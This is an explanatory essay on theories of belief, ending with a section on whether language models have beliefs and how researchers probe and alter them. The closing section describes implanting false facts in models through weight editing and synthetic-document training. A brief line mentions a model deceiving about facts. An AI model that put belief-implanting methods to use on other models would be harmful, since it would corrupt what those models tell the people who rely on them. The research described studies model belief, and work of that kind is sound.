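Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but $1 was not. The badly paid students had evidence that they had behaved badly, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the chores had been fun, so that they hadn't lied. (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also say that the well-paid students still thought the task was terrible, but −0.05 is almost exactly the middle of the scale.)

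The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a simpler explanation in 1967. The students might have worked out their opinions from their own behaviour, as an onlooker would: "I said it was fun, and hardly anyone paid me to say so, so I suppose I liked it." This fits Ryle's view that we learn about ourselves in much the same way as we learn about others. Later evidence suggests that discomfort does play a part. In a 1974 experiment, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a dummy pill, and those who expected it to make them tense did not change their opinions in the usual way, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease. Schwitzgebel can accept that discomfort plays a part, because he counts feelings among a believer's dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that he can list the discomfort but can't explain it.

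It is unclear how reliable the effect itself is. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a test of a related design, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they could refuse. Others wrote one with little choice, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Dissonance theory predicts that people who choose freely will change their minds more, because they can't blame anybody else for what they wrote. The researchers found no significant difference between free choice and little choice. People who argued against their own opinion did end up closer to the view they had defended than people who wrote the neutral essay, but they may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

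This large test of a standard method did not find the main effect, although it wasn't a repeat of the experiment with $1 and $20, and a defender could say that the participants with little choice still felt responsible for their essays.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experiments in which people rank a set of items, such as twelve albums, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The chosen album tends to rise and the other tends to fall. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this could happen even if nobody changed their mind, because a single ranking is a slightly unreliable guide to what someone likes. If you rank one album sixth and another seventh but then choose the seventh, you may well have preferred it all along, and you are likely to rank it higher the second time. Studies that correct for this problem have still tended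 to find some effect of choosing. So people probably adjust their opinions to fit what they have done, but the evidence is far from establishing the "laws of dissonance" that are supposed to govern Juliet's stored beliefs.

### Believing under distraction

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see some reason to think that people acquire beliefs automatically, including ones they don't consciously endorse. If so, Juliet might have stored a racist claim as a belief just by hearing it and not rejecting it quickly enough.

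The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. He contrasted Descartes, who thought we first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it, with Spinoza, who thought understanding a statement involves accepting it. If Spinoza was right, rejecting a statement takes an extra step, and distraction should interfere with rejecting more than with accepting.

In 1990, Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone had people read made-up statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as that a "monishna" is a star. A moment after each statement, the screen showed whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone also sounded, and participants had to press a button. When nothing interrupted them, they later identified 55 per cent of the false statements as false. With the interruption, this fell to 35 per cent. The interruption made little difference to true statements,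 which they identified correctly 55 per cent of the time without it and 58 per cent with it.

Three years later, Gilbert and colleagues had people read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. Some readers also had to watch for a particular digit. These distracted readers recommended about eleven years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse, and about six when they made it seem milder. The undistracted readers recommended about seven and six years, respectively.

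Uri Hasson and colleagues argued in 2005 that the result depends on the kind of statement. Learning that a monishna is *not* a star gives you almost nothing worth remembering, but learning that a man does not own a television helps you form a picture of him. Distraction no longer made people treat false statements as true when it was informative to learn that they were false. In 2009, Tobias Richter and colleagues found that distracted people could also reject false statements if they already knew enough about the subject.

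The later work supports only a narrower version of Gilbert's claim, that distracted people sometimes go on to treat an unfamiliar false statement as true. This fits Juliet poorly, because she is a professor who knows the research on race and intelligence well. She might have picked up a false claim about race and intelligence as a child, but the experiments don't show how long such an effect lasts. They also don't show that a distracted reader who recommends a longer prison sentence has stored a belief. Schwitzgebel would want to know what else the reader does with the false statement before saying that she believes it.

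### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

Schwitzgebel replies to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum in "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!", a chapter for a 2026 Oxford collection. He criticises what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism. According to an excerpt from the chapter, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2025), this view holds that someone who believes something normally has a stored representation with exactly that content. It also holds that the representation is either present or absent, with few cases in between, and that when people act rationally, they do so because particular stored beliefs and desires interact, rather than other, closely related ones. Schwitzgebel raises three problems for the view.

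He calls one the Problem of Causal Specification. Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. Did she act on a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are at least three cheap beers in the usual place? Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd to tell someone they had picked the wrong one, just as it would be absurd to look for a single sentence that states the exact cause of the First World War. Similarly, when Juliet undervalues an essay, is she using a representation about black people in general, about black philosophy students, or about the student who wrote it?

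Dismissing the question in advance seems too quick. An engineer could find out exactly which entry in the chess program's record of the board led it to move its queen, and it wouldn't be absurd to correct a colleague who named the wrong one. Experiments might also narrow down the possibilities for Juliet, for example by testing whether she underestimates black chess players. But Schwitzgebel is right that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation of Juliet is incomplete until they say which racist belief she has stored.

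The Problem of Tacit Belief, which came up earlier with the number of planets, takes a new form for someone with contradictory beliefs. Representationalists often say that people also believe whatever they could quickly infer from what they have stored. But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so Juliet would believe everything, including that the moon is made of cheese. A good answer is that she keeps the contradictory claims in separate stores, because she can't infer anything from the two together if her mind never combines them.

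Schwitzgebel's remaining problem, the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, is about gradual change and cases like Juliet's. Suppose a man slowly forgets an old acquaintance's name over many years. When does he stop believing that this was her name? Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a representation can stay in storage while becoming harder to reach. The man might still recognise the name in a list after he can no longer recall it. This sensible reply shows that representationalists can allow for degrees. Schwitzgebel had said in 2010 that they could accept in-between beliefs, because a representation might play only part of the causal role that belief requires.

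Schwitzgebel thinks flexible representationalists face a dilemma. They could say that anyone with the right dispositions thereby counts as having the stored representation, but then they agree with him and are using a misleading word. Or they could make definite claims about how the mind stores things, but those claims are more likely to turn out false.

In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that people have when they believe, say, that their daughter is at school. In 2022 he was more cautious, saying that such a discovery would weaken his case but might not destroy it, since dispositions would still be what we care about when we ask what someone believes. The later position fits his theory better, because even if researchers found two representations in Juliet's brain, her students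 would still want to know how she was going to treat them.

### Do beliefs cause actions?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also object that dispositionalists can't explain how beliefs cause behaviour. They argue that if Juliet's dispositions have causal power, it must come from something underneath them. They rule out a particular kind of brain state for each belief, because nobody has found any such match, and conclude that the causal power must come from mental representations, which would defeat dispositionalism. But the chess program suggests that the representations underneath a disposition may have different contents from the belief we ascribe.

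Bantegnie (2025), in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, goes further and denies that beliefs cause actions at all. His article appears in a special issue of Studia Semiotyczne, *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), on a book in which Krzysztof Posłajko argues that beliefs exist but are not real, meaning that they don't form a natural kind. Posłajko thinks that ordinary people are committed to inner causes when they say things like "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health." Bantegnie answers that "because" often has nothing to do with causes. Seven is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it, but nobody thinks that this *causes* it to be prime. He holds that acting on a belief is part of having it, not an effect of it. He accepts that something can cause a person to acquire a belief.

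Suppose that Juliet gives a black student's essay a B. She is disposed to mark down weak arguments, and she is also disposed to underestimate black students. We want to know which disposition explains this B, and that looks like a question about causes. Bantegnie could reply that we should ask what mark she would have given the same essay from a white student. If she would have given it an A, her bias explains the B. This test works in many cases, but not when the essay has a flaw that would have earned a B even from a white student, and Juliet decided on the B when she saw the student's name, without ever noticing the flaw. To describe that case, we need to know what happened in Juliet as she was marking.

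Bantegnie also proposes two ways of deciding whether beliefs are real that don't rule dispositions out from the start. Psychologists could test whether the dispositions that make up a belief regularly occur together, or neuroscientists could test whether they have the same basis in every believer. If people were usually as divided as Juliet, on everyday matters as well as race, beliefs would fail the first test. But most people who say there is beer in the fridge do look for it there, so a few cases like hers are no great threat to the claim that beliefs are real.

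### The umbrella

Geach had an older objection to defining beliefs as dispositions to behave. Suppose that someone tries to define the belief that it will rain as follows:

1. Tom believes that it will rain if and only if he would take an umbrella when he goes out.
2. But Tom might believe that it will rain and leave his umbrella at home because he likes getting wet. So we have to add "if he wants to stay dry".
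3. He might also think that his umbrella is broken. So we have to add "and if he believes that his umbrella works".
4. We now need to define wanting to stay dry. A natural suggestion is that Tom wants to stay dry if he would take an umbrella *when he believes that it will rain*.
5. So we have defined the belief by mentioning the desire, and the desire by mentioning the belief.

A longer list of behaviour wouldn't help, because what Tom does always depends on what else he believes and wants. This is a decisive objection to defining each belief separately without using any mental words, but neither Bantegnie nor Schwitzgebel is trying to do that. Bantegnie distinguishes his non-reductive dispositionalism from behaviourism, which he considers a dead end. Schwitzgebel includes surprise and inference in his stereotypes. Their accounts can still be informative, just as it is informative to learn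 that honest people dislike deceiving others, even though we can't explain deception without mentioning beliefs.

David Lewis showed in 1972 how someone could remove the mental words and still avoid the circle. The method is called Ramsification, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Its main idea is to define all the states at once, by their places in a single network. Here is a tiny theory about Tom, with the letters *x* and *y* in place of the words for his belief and his desire:

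- Dark clouds and bad forecasts tend to put Tom in state *x*.
- Memories of ruined clothes tend to put him in state *y*.
- When he is in both *x* and *y*, he tends to pick up an umbrella on his way out. When he is in only one of them, he doesn't.

If we call this theory *T*(*x*, *y*), we can say that Tom believes that it will rain if and only if there are states *x* and *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*) is true and Tom is in *x*. He wants to stay dry if and only if there are such states and he is in *y*. Neither definition uses the word "believe" or "want". The theory does use another mental word, "memories", but a fuller theory would give memories their own letter. Lewis compared the method to a detective's account of how three conspirators, X, Y and Z, committed a murder, where we learn what each of them did before we know who they are.

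A real theory would need a huge number of clauses, because many other pairs of states could fit a theory this small. Some of the clauses would also be false of some people, so Lewis allowed states to count if they *nearly* fit. In the full theory, a single state should lead people both to say that the races are equally intelligent and to be unsurprised when a black student says something clever. If one state produces Juliet's speeches and another produces her surprise, neither fits very well, and Lewis's method, like Schwitzgebel's account, gives no plain yes or no about whether she believes the races are equally intelligent.

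The method also leaves open what *x* and *y* are. They could be stored sentences, as Fodor thought, or patterns of activity spread across Tom's brain. But there must be two states that combine to make him pick up the umbrella. Someone without two such states could still have exactly Tom's outward habits in every kind of weather. That person would fit a purely behavioural definition of the belief but not Lewis's.

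## The lookup table: right answers with no reasoning inside

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that comes close to having all of Tom's outward habits without any inner states that combine to produce them. It would hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour by looking up every reply in an enormous list. Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, something can be disposed to talk exactly as a thinker would without thinking.

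### A definition without a judge

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought this made intelligence depend too much on how gullible the judge was. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum had written a simple program that picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

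Block therefore considered a definition that needs no judge. On this definition, to be intelligent is to have the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. "Intelligent" here means able to think at all, not clever. Block wrote "capacity" instead of "disposition" to include people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

The definition survives some older objections to behaviourism, such as the objection that a good actor can pretend to be in pain without being in pain. It is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block designed his machine to imitate intelligence perfectly without having any.

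### How the machine works

1. The programmers go through every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. They keep a string only if every second sentence is a reasonable reply to what came before. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. The judge types "Do you play chess?"
3. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with this sentence. It picks one at random and types its second sentence, which might be "Only with my nephew."
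4. The judge types "Who wins?" The machine finds the strings that begin with these three sentences in this order, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.
5. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

The list also has replies to anything else the judge could have asked at any point, so the machine *would* have answered well whatever the judge had typed. This is why it threatens accounts of thinking based on dispositions.

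Suppose the judge asks what 17 times 6 is and the machine types "102". It hasn't multiplied anything. If the programmers had put "103" in those strings by mistake, it would have typed "103", but it might still have typed "102" when the judge asked for 6 times 17. By contrast, if the woman on the park bench thought that seven sixes were 43, she would get both questions wrong, and 27 times 6 as well.

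Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block admits he can't say exactly what the processing must be like for behaviour to be intelligent, beyond having a certain "richness". He doesn't need to, just as we don't need a better definition of life to reject one that includes paper clips.

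Block reads *The Concept of Mind* as a direct attack on psychologism. Ryle did distinguish the boy who knows a multiplication answer by rote from the boy who works it out, and he could have told them apart by setting a new problem. That test would not work on Block's machine, because its table already contains an answer to every problem that fits into an hour-long conversation.

### Counting the strings

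If each place in a conversation can be filled by any of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 × 10,000, or 10⁸, strings of two words. Every further word multiplies the total by 10,000. For a conversation of 1,000 words, the programmers would have to sift 10,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, strings. Most of these are gibberish, but if even one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were sensible, the machine would have to store 10³⁰⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

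Block's own rough figure is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, assuming that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences and that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. He also describes a smaller version, which stores the conversations as a branching tree with a single reply to each remark. On his figures, if the judge types half the sentences, the tree still has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches.

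The same arithmetic shows that a language model can't be such a table. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its model Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion (10¹²) three-word strings, so the model has about one parameter for each of them, and far too few for four-word strings. Yet it can answer questions hundreds of words long that nobody has asked before, so it must use the same parameters to answer many different questions. It may also have memorised particular passages.

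### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is criticising a definition and an imaginary case can refute a definition. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, we could object that a married man might live alone, and we wouldn't need to find one who does. Block also suggests that the machine might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

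His reply counts against the view that thinking just is the capacity to talk sensibly, but talk is still very good evidence of thinking. No machine in our universe could store all those conversations, so anything that talks well for an hour on any subject must be producing its replies in some way that needs less storage. We would still need to find out whether that way counts as thinking.

Dennett suggested adding this point to the definition, so that a machine is intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an explosive growth in what it has to search. Block answers that this concedes his main claim, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He seems right, because a dispositionalist who relies on the table's size has to explain why size matters, and the natural explanation is that a smaller machine would have to work out its answers.

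### The end of the hour

Another reply is that the machine lacks a thinker's dispositions even during the hour, because it would not do what a thinker would do if the conversation ran longer. Aunt Bertha could carry on for another ten minutes if the judge wanted to, but the machine has nothing stored for the sixty-first minute.

Block can remove this difference by making the table longer. People's dispositions are limited too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A table that covered a human lifetime would have replies for any conversation a person could live to have. Someone might object that people would go on indefinitely if they never died, got bored or ran out of memory. Block accepts that this may be true, but points out that it describes people's mental mechanisms and not just their behaviour. The length limit therefore distinguishes people from the one-hour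 machine, but not from a machine with a long enough table.

Requiring the right actions as well as the right words doesn't rule out a lookup table. Block argues that a robot's eyes could produce a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures of a given size are possible, so in principle programmers could list what the robot should do after every series of them. The robot could then skate warily on thin ice by looking up each movement.

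### Who thought of the pun?

If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first. A defender of behaviourism might say that the conversation does show intelligence, but that we have credited it to the wrong thing. Block agrees that the intelligence is the programmers', but he denies that the same is true of every machine people design. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it could make puns they had never thought of.

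But the programmers can't be the whole explanation. In a footnote, Block imagines that the table came about by cosmic accident, so nobody had ever thought of the pun. He holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only match strings and copy out the next sentence. The example of 17 times 6 supports him, because the accidental table's answer would be just as unconnected to its other answers as the original table's.

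Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with lines that a friend whispers to him. Reciting a declaration of love is a different act from making one, much as twitching differs from winking. But nothing the machine types, or would type, distinguishes reciting from conversing. To know that it is only reciting, we have to know where its sentences come from, which is close to what Block argued.

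### Pain without a wince

Block's machine has the behaviour without the mind. Hilary Putnam had already imagined people with the opposite combination in *Brains and Behaviour* (1968), which he first gave as a talk in 1961. He describes "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They dislike pain as much as we do, but admit to it only in calm, pleasant voices. Their descendants, the "super-super-spartans", won't even admit to it. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family, but he pretends not to know what the word "pain" means.

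Putnam concludes that no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, even if we add "normally" or "probably". He compares pain to polio. When doctors discovered the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio, because the disease was the usual cause of the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Similarly, he thinks pain is what usually causes people to wince.

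Putnam argues that scientists could find out whether the super-super-spartans were in pain, though a behaviourist might say that nobody ever could. Scientists might learn to decode people's unspoken thoughts from waves given off by their brains, then find the same waves coming from the super-super-spartans and decode complaints about the pain.

This is a good argument against defining pain by outward behaviour, but it is weaker against Ryle. He counted pains among the few private events he accepted, and his account of belief included shuddering and imagining as well as outward acts. The super-super-spartan has a strong urge to scream, which he suppresses. A similar case about belief would be people who think the ice is thin but are too proud to say so or to skate carefully. If they still dread the middle of the pond and feel relieved when they reach the bank, they have much of what Ryle included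 in belief.

### The alien and the balsa-wood believer

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), Schwitzgebel argues that belief depends only on readily observed facts, which he takes to include conscious experience. He imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils and exclaims in its own language. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. It has the feelings that go with these reactions, but its inner workings are as different from ours as they could be. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

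Schwitzgebel adds a practical argument. Suppose we reserved "believe" for creatures built like us and said that the alien "schmelieves" that the dungarees are hideous. We mostly want to know how others will act, feel and reason, so we would soon want a third word for what believers and schmelievers have in common. He thinks this third word would mean what "believe" should have meant all along.

Block can agree about the alien. He imagines Martians whose minds work on very different principles from ours and says it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent. His psychologism rules out one kind of processing but doesn't require any particular kind.

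Schwitzgebel's other example is harder to accept. He points out that, on purely behavioural views, something made of solid, uniform balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like a person who believed it. He presumes that such a thing is physically impossible, and his own account also requires a believer to have the right experiences. But his account would still credit Block's robot with beliefs if it somehow had those experiences, so anyone who finds that absurd should reject superficialism.

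The balsa-wood believer is so strange partly because nothing inside it could explain why it recoils from dungarees and not from curtains. Block's table at least contains an explanation of each reply.

### Why the glass breaks

Ryle and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong disagreed about whether a disposition needs such an explanation. Ryle held that "this glass is brittle", like "John knows French", entitles us to keep making predictions but doesn't report a hidden state. Some people feel that a hidden process in a wire that conducts electricity must support our predictions about it, as rails support a train. Ryle replied that they infer this process from the success of our ordinary predictions. If every inference needs such support, their own inference needs a further hidden process, and so on forever.

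This complaint is fair against someone who posits a hidden link only to justify predictions we already make, but not against a scientist who examines the glass. Manufacturers who know how its molecules and internal stresses are arranged can make a car window that breaks into small, blunt pieces. They couldn't have learned how to do this just from being entitled to expect glass to break.

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong identified a disposition with the inner state that causes its effects. On this view, as Place explains, the brittleness of a pane of glass *is* its molecular structure. According to *Dispositions, states and causes*, a paper in *Analysis*, Armstrong also held that we must be able, in principle, to describe the state without mentioning the disposition. Otherwise, like the doctor in Molière's play, we could "explain" why opium makes people sleep by saying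 it has a power to make people sleep.

Armstrong treated the mind in the same way. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), explains that Armstrong thought we first pick out mental states by what they cause, especially behaviour, and scientists can then discover which brain states have those effects. The belief that the ice is thin would be whatever state in the skater's brain causes the warnings and the wary skating.

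Another argument supports Armstrong's claim that there must be something in the believer now. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a dead wire live at the instant anything touches it. Current would flow if you touched the wire, but the wire isn't live yet. Similarly, suppose a man has no idea what the capital of Australia is, but a friend will whisper "Canberra" through his earpiece as soon as anyone asks. He would give the right answer if asked, yet he doesn't believe it beforehand. Place replies that statements about dispositions include an unspoken "other things being equal", which excludes such devices. That may protect Ryle's "if" statements from these counterexamples, but we then have to say what must stay equal, which is hard to do without mentioning the state of the wire or the man.

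Ryle also denied that brittleness could be a cause, because he thought only events were causes. Place disagrees, since the stone would not have broken the glass if the glass had not been brittle. He agrees with Armstrong on this, but thinks an engine's structure causes its horsepower and is distinct from it. If so, something in the skater's brain could cause her readiness to skate warily, while her belief would be the readiness itself.

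Place's view makes it easier to say what Schwitzgebel's alien shares with a person who hates plaid dungarees. A biscuit and a wine glass have very different structures, but both are brittle because both break easily. Armstrong can reply that he identifies only *this* glass's brittleness with *this* glass's structure, and that the alien's belief is one inner state and the person's another. The two views then differ mainly in whether "belief" refers to the readiness or to the state behind it, and Schwitzgebel prefers the readiness.

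An inner cause is not enough for belief. If the judge asks Block's machine where Paris is, a stored sentence saying that Paris is in France causes it to give the right answer. The machine therefore has an inner sentence that matches what it seems to believe, which the rival chess program lacked. But Fodor wouldn't call that a belief either, because the sentence never combines with another to produce a third. If the judge then asks whether someone in Paris is in France, the machine looks up the answer in a different part of the list instead of inferring it from the first sentence.

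## The language model asked a factual question: behaviour or internal states?

When asked for the capital of France, a present-day language model answers "Paris". Block's machine would look up the same answer, but a language model has far too little storage to work that way, so it has to compute the answer. Researchers can investigate in two ways whether the model believes that Paris is the capital of France. They can ask it thousands of related questions, starting afresh each time, and see how it answers. They can also record every number in the computation and look for something that represents the claim as true.

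A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers, where each list picks up information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last token's final list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The model's parameters, or weights, govern these steps and normally stay the same after training. The lists it produces while processing a particular text are called activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the weights would hold a standing belief about Paris and the activations an occurrent judgement about it.

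### Belief with an asterisk

On Schwitzgebel's theory, a believer needs the right conscious experiences as well as the right behaviour. He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any machine is conscious, but he thinks we will want to talk about what machines believe anyway. Schwitzgebel therefore defines "belief*", which leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets five conditions:

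1. When someone asks it directly, it consistently says that Paris is the capital.
2. It often says so when the fact matters to something else it is writing, such as advice about where to find a foreign embassy in France.
3. It rarely denies that Paris is the capital, claims not to know, or denies something that plainly follows.
4. It combines the fact with its other beliefs*. If it also believes* that the Louvre is in Paris, it will tend to conclude that the Louvre is in the French capital.
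5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives evidence that Paris is not the capital.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models did very well on widely known facts like this one and much worse on others. He asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. The model is now old, but its reply is an example of failing the third and fourth conditions.

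The conditions have no sharp boundaries, and Schwitzgebel doesn't want any. He thinks we can say that a model believes* something if that is accurate enough for our purposes. Hospital staff might want to know whether their robot believes* that the pills are in the second drawer. If somebody moves the pills while the robot is away, it will go to the wrong drawer, and we can explain this by saying it believes* they are still there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon say "believes" without the asterisk.

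Belief* is useful for predicting what a model will say, but a big enough version of Block's lookup table would also meet all five conditions. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he doesn't claim that belief* is the same as belief. The lookup table is a problem only for someone who wants to use the five conditions to show that a model thinks.

Behaviour may also be a poor guide to what a model would do in a new situation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can learn which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they choose turns out to be true. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't collect the money and may not want it. They therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark in working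 out what to write.

### Training a probe

The usual tool for this search is a linear probe, the simplest kind of the probes that researchers used on chess networks. They train and test it as follows:

1. They collect many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Madrid is the capital of Norway".
2. They run each statement through the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. Call this list of numbers *h*.
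3. They fit the formula *p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*). Here *w* is another list of numbers, as long as *h*, and *b* is a single number. To find *w*·*h*, they multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and add up the results. The sigmoid function turns any total *z* into a number between 0 and 1, namely 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). They adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
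4. They test the probe on new statements, preferably of a different kind.
5. They alter the model's activations and see whether its output changes.

The probe receives only the activations, not the statements. A real *h* contains thousands of numbers, but suppose it had two, and training gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. If "Paris is the capital of France" produces *h* = (1.5, 0.5), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and *p* is about 0.88, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

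For the last step, the researchers could subtract 0.8 times *w* from *h*, which gives (−0.1, 1.3). The total is now −2 and *p* is about 0.12. They then let the model continue from the altered activations. If they had asked it whether the statement was true, and it now tends to answer "false", they have evidence that it was using what the probe found. If it still answers "true", the probe may have found information that the model contains but doesn't use for this purpose. The first result would be like an engineer changing the chess program's move by changing its record of the square e5.

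### "Paris is not the capital of France"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their statements included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

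Later research suggests why. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who concluded that models keep track of truth along two directions in their activations. One is a general direction, on which true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other. The other direction is sensitive to whether the statement contains a negation, and it swaps the sides when there is one:

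| Statement | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | + | + |
| Lyon is the capital of France | − | − |
| Paris is not the capital of France | − | + |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | + | − |

Training a probe only on statements like the first two doesn't distinguish the directions, because both separate true from false perfectly on those statements. The probe will probably learn a mixture of the directions and do badly on the last two statements. Researchers can identify the general direction by including negations in the training set, and Bürger and colleagues found that this direction also works on new topics.

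So the early failure shows how easily a probe can pick up something that happens to accompany truth in the researchers' examples, but not that language models lack an internal representation of truth. Researchers can easily add negated statements to their examples, but other confusions are harder to remove, because nearly every statement they can confidently label as true is also one that most experts accept and that anyone can check online.

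### Four standards for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet before we call it belief-like. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** On subjects where we would expect the model to be right, the representation should mostly mark true statements as true. This rules out a pattern that marks "Paris is the capital of France" as false along with many other well-known facts.
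- **Coherence.** The representation should respect logic and ignore mere changes of wording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". This rules out the early probes.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the representation should work for capitals, numbers, plants and everything else. This rules out a collection of separate tricks, each of which works on one subject.
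- **Use.** The model should use the representation, as it would use a belief, in working out what to write. This rules out information that a probe can extract but that plays no part in the model's answers.

Accuracy doesn't require a model to be right about everything. We can't use "Humans have free will" to test a probe, because we don't know how to label it. Herrmann and Levinstein begin with true beliefs because these should help explain why a model performs so well. They hope the resulting method can later find false beliefs too.

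Use is the hardest standard to test. If researchers change a representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, they know the model should now prefer "is" to "are". A belief has no fixed effect like this, because what a believer does depends on what else it believes and wants, as Geach said about Tom and his umbrella. For example, a model trying to deceive us about France would also need to represent which city is the capital.

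Uniformity seems less like a requirement for belief. If a person's brain stored facts about cities and facts about numbers in completely different ways, we would still say she believed both. Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since researchers can't do much with a representation they have to find again for every topic. They also note that better methods may reveal uniformity that simple probes miss.

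### Making a model believe something false

Researchers can test both approaches by changing what a model says about a fact and seeing what else changes. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located activations that seemed important when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited the weights so that it wrote "Rome" instead. As Chalmers explains, the edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed more than one sentence, but less than we would expect if the model had come to believe the tower was in Rome.

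*Believe It or Not* (2025) compares this kind of editing with two other methods: stating the false fact in the prompt, and training the model on documents, written by another model, that treat the fact as true. The researchers tested how far the fact carried over to related questions, including estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it survived when the model was challenged or asked to examine its own answer. They also used linear probes to see whether the model represented the implanted fact in the same way as facts it had already learned.

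Prompting and editing did not implant false facts deeply, but training on documents often did, and the model then treated them much like its genuine knowledge. However, false facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle, and the probes could still distinguish them from genuine ones. Researchers might well have this difficulty if they tried to convince a model that Lyon was the capital of France, because the claim would contradict so much else that the model had learned.

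In an appendix, the researchers report that the original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on those documents still changed its output. People don't normally believe a newspaper they recognise as a forgery. Training therefore seems to work rather differently from persuading someone with evidence, even if the resulting state behaves like a belief.

A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to get the same effect without training a separate model on each fact. The researchers trained one model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document so that the model would learn to treat whatever was in the tag as true. This worked better than just telling the original model the false fact, but the model gave up the fact when someone kept disagreeing.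 For comparison, the researchers also trained 25 models on one fact each, using 10,000 documents per model, and these held on to their facts better under pressure.

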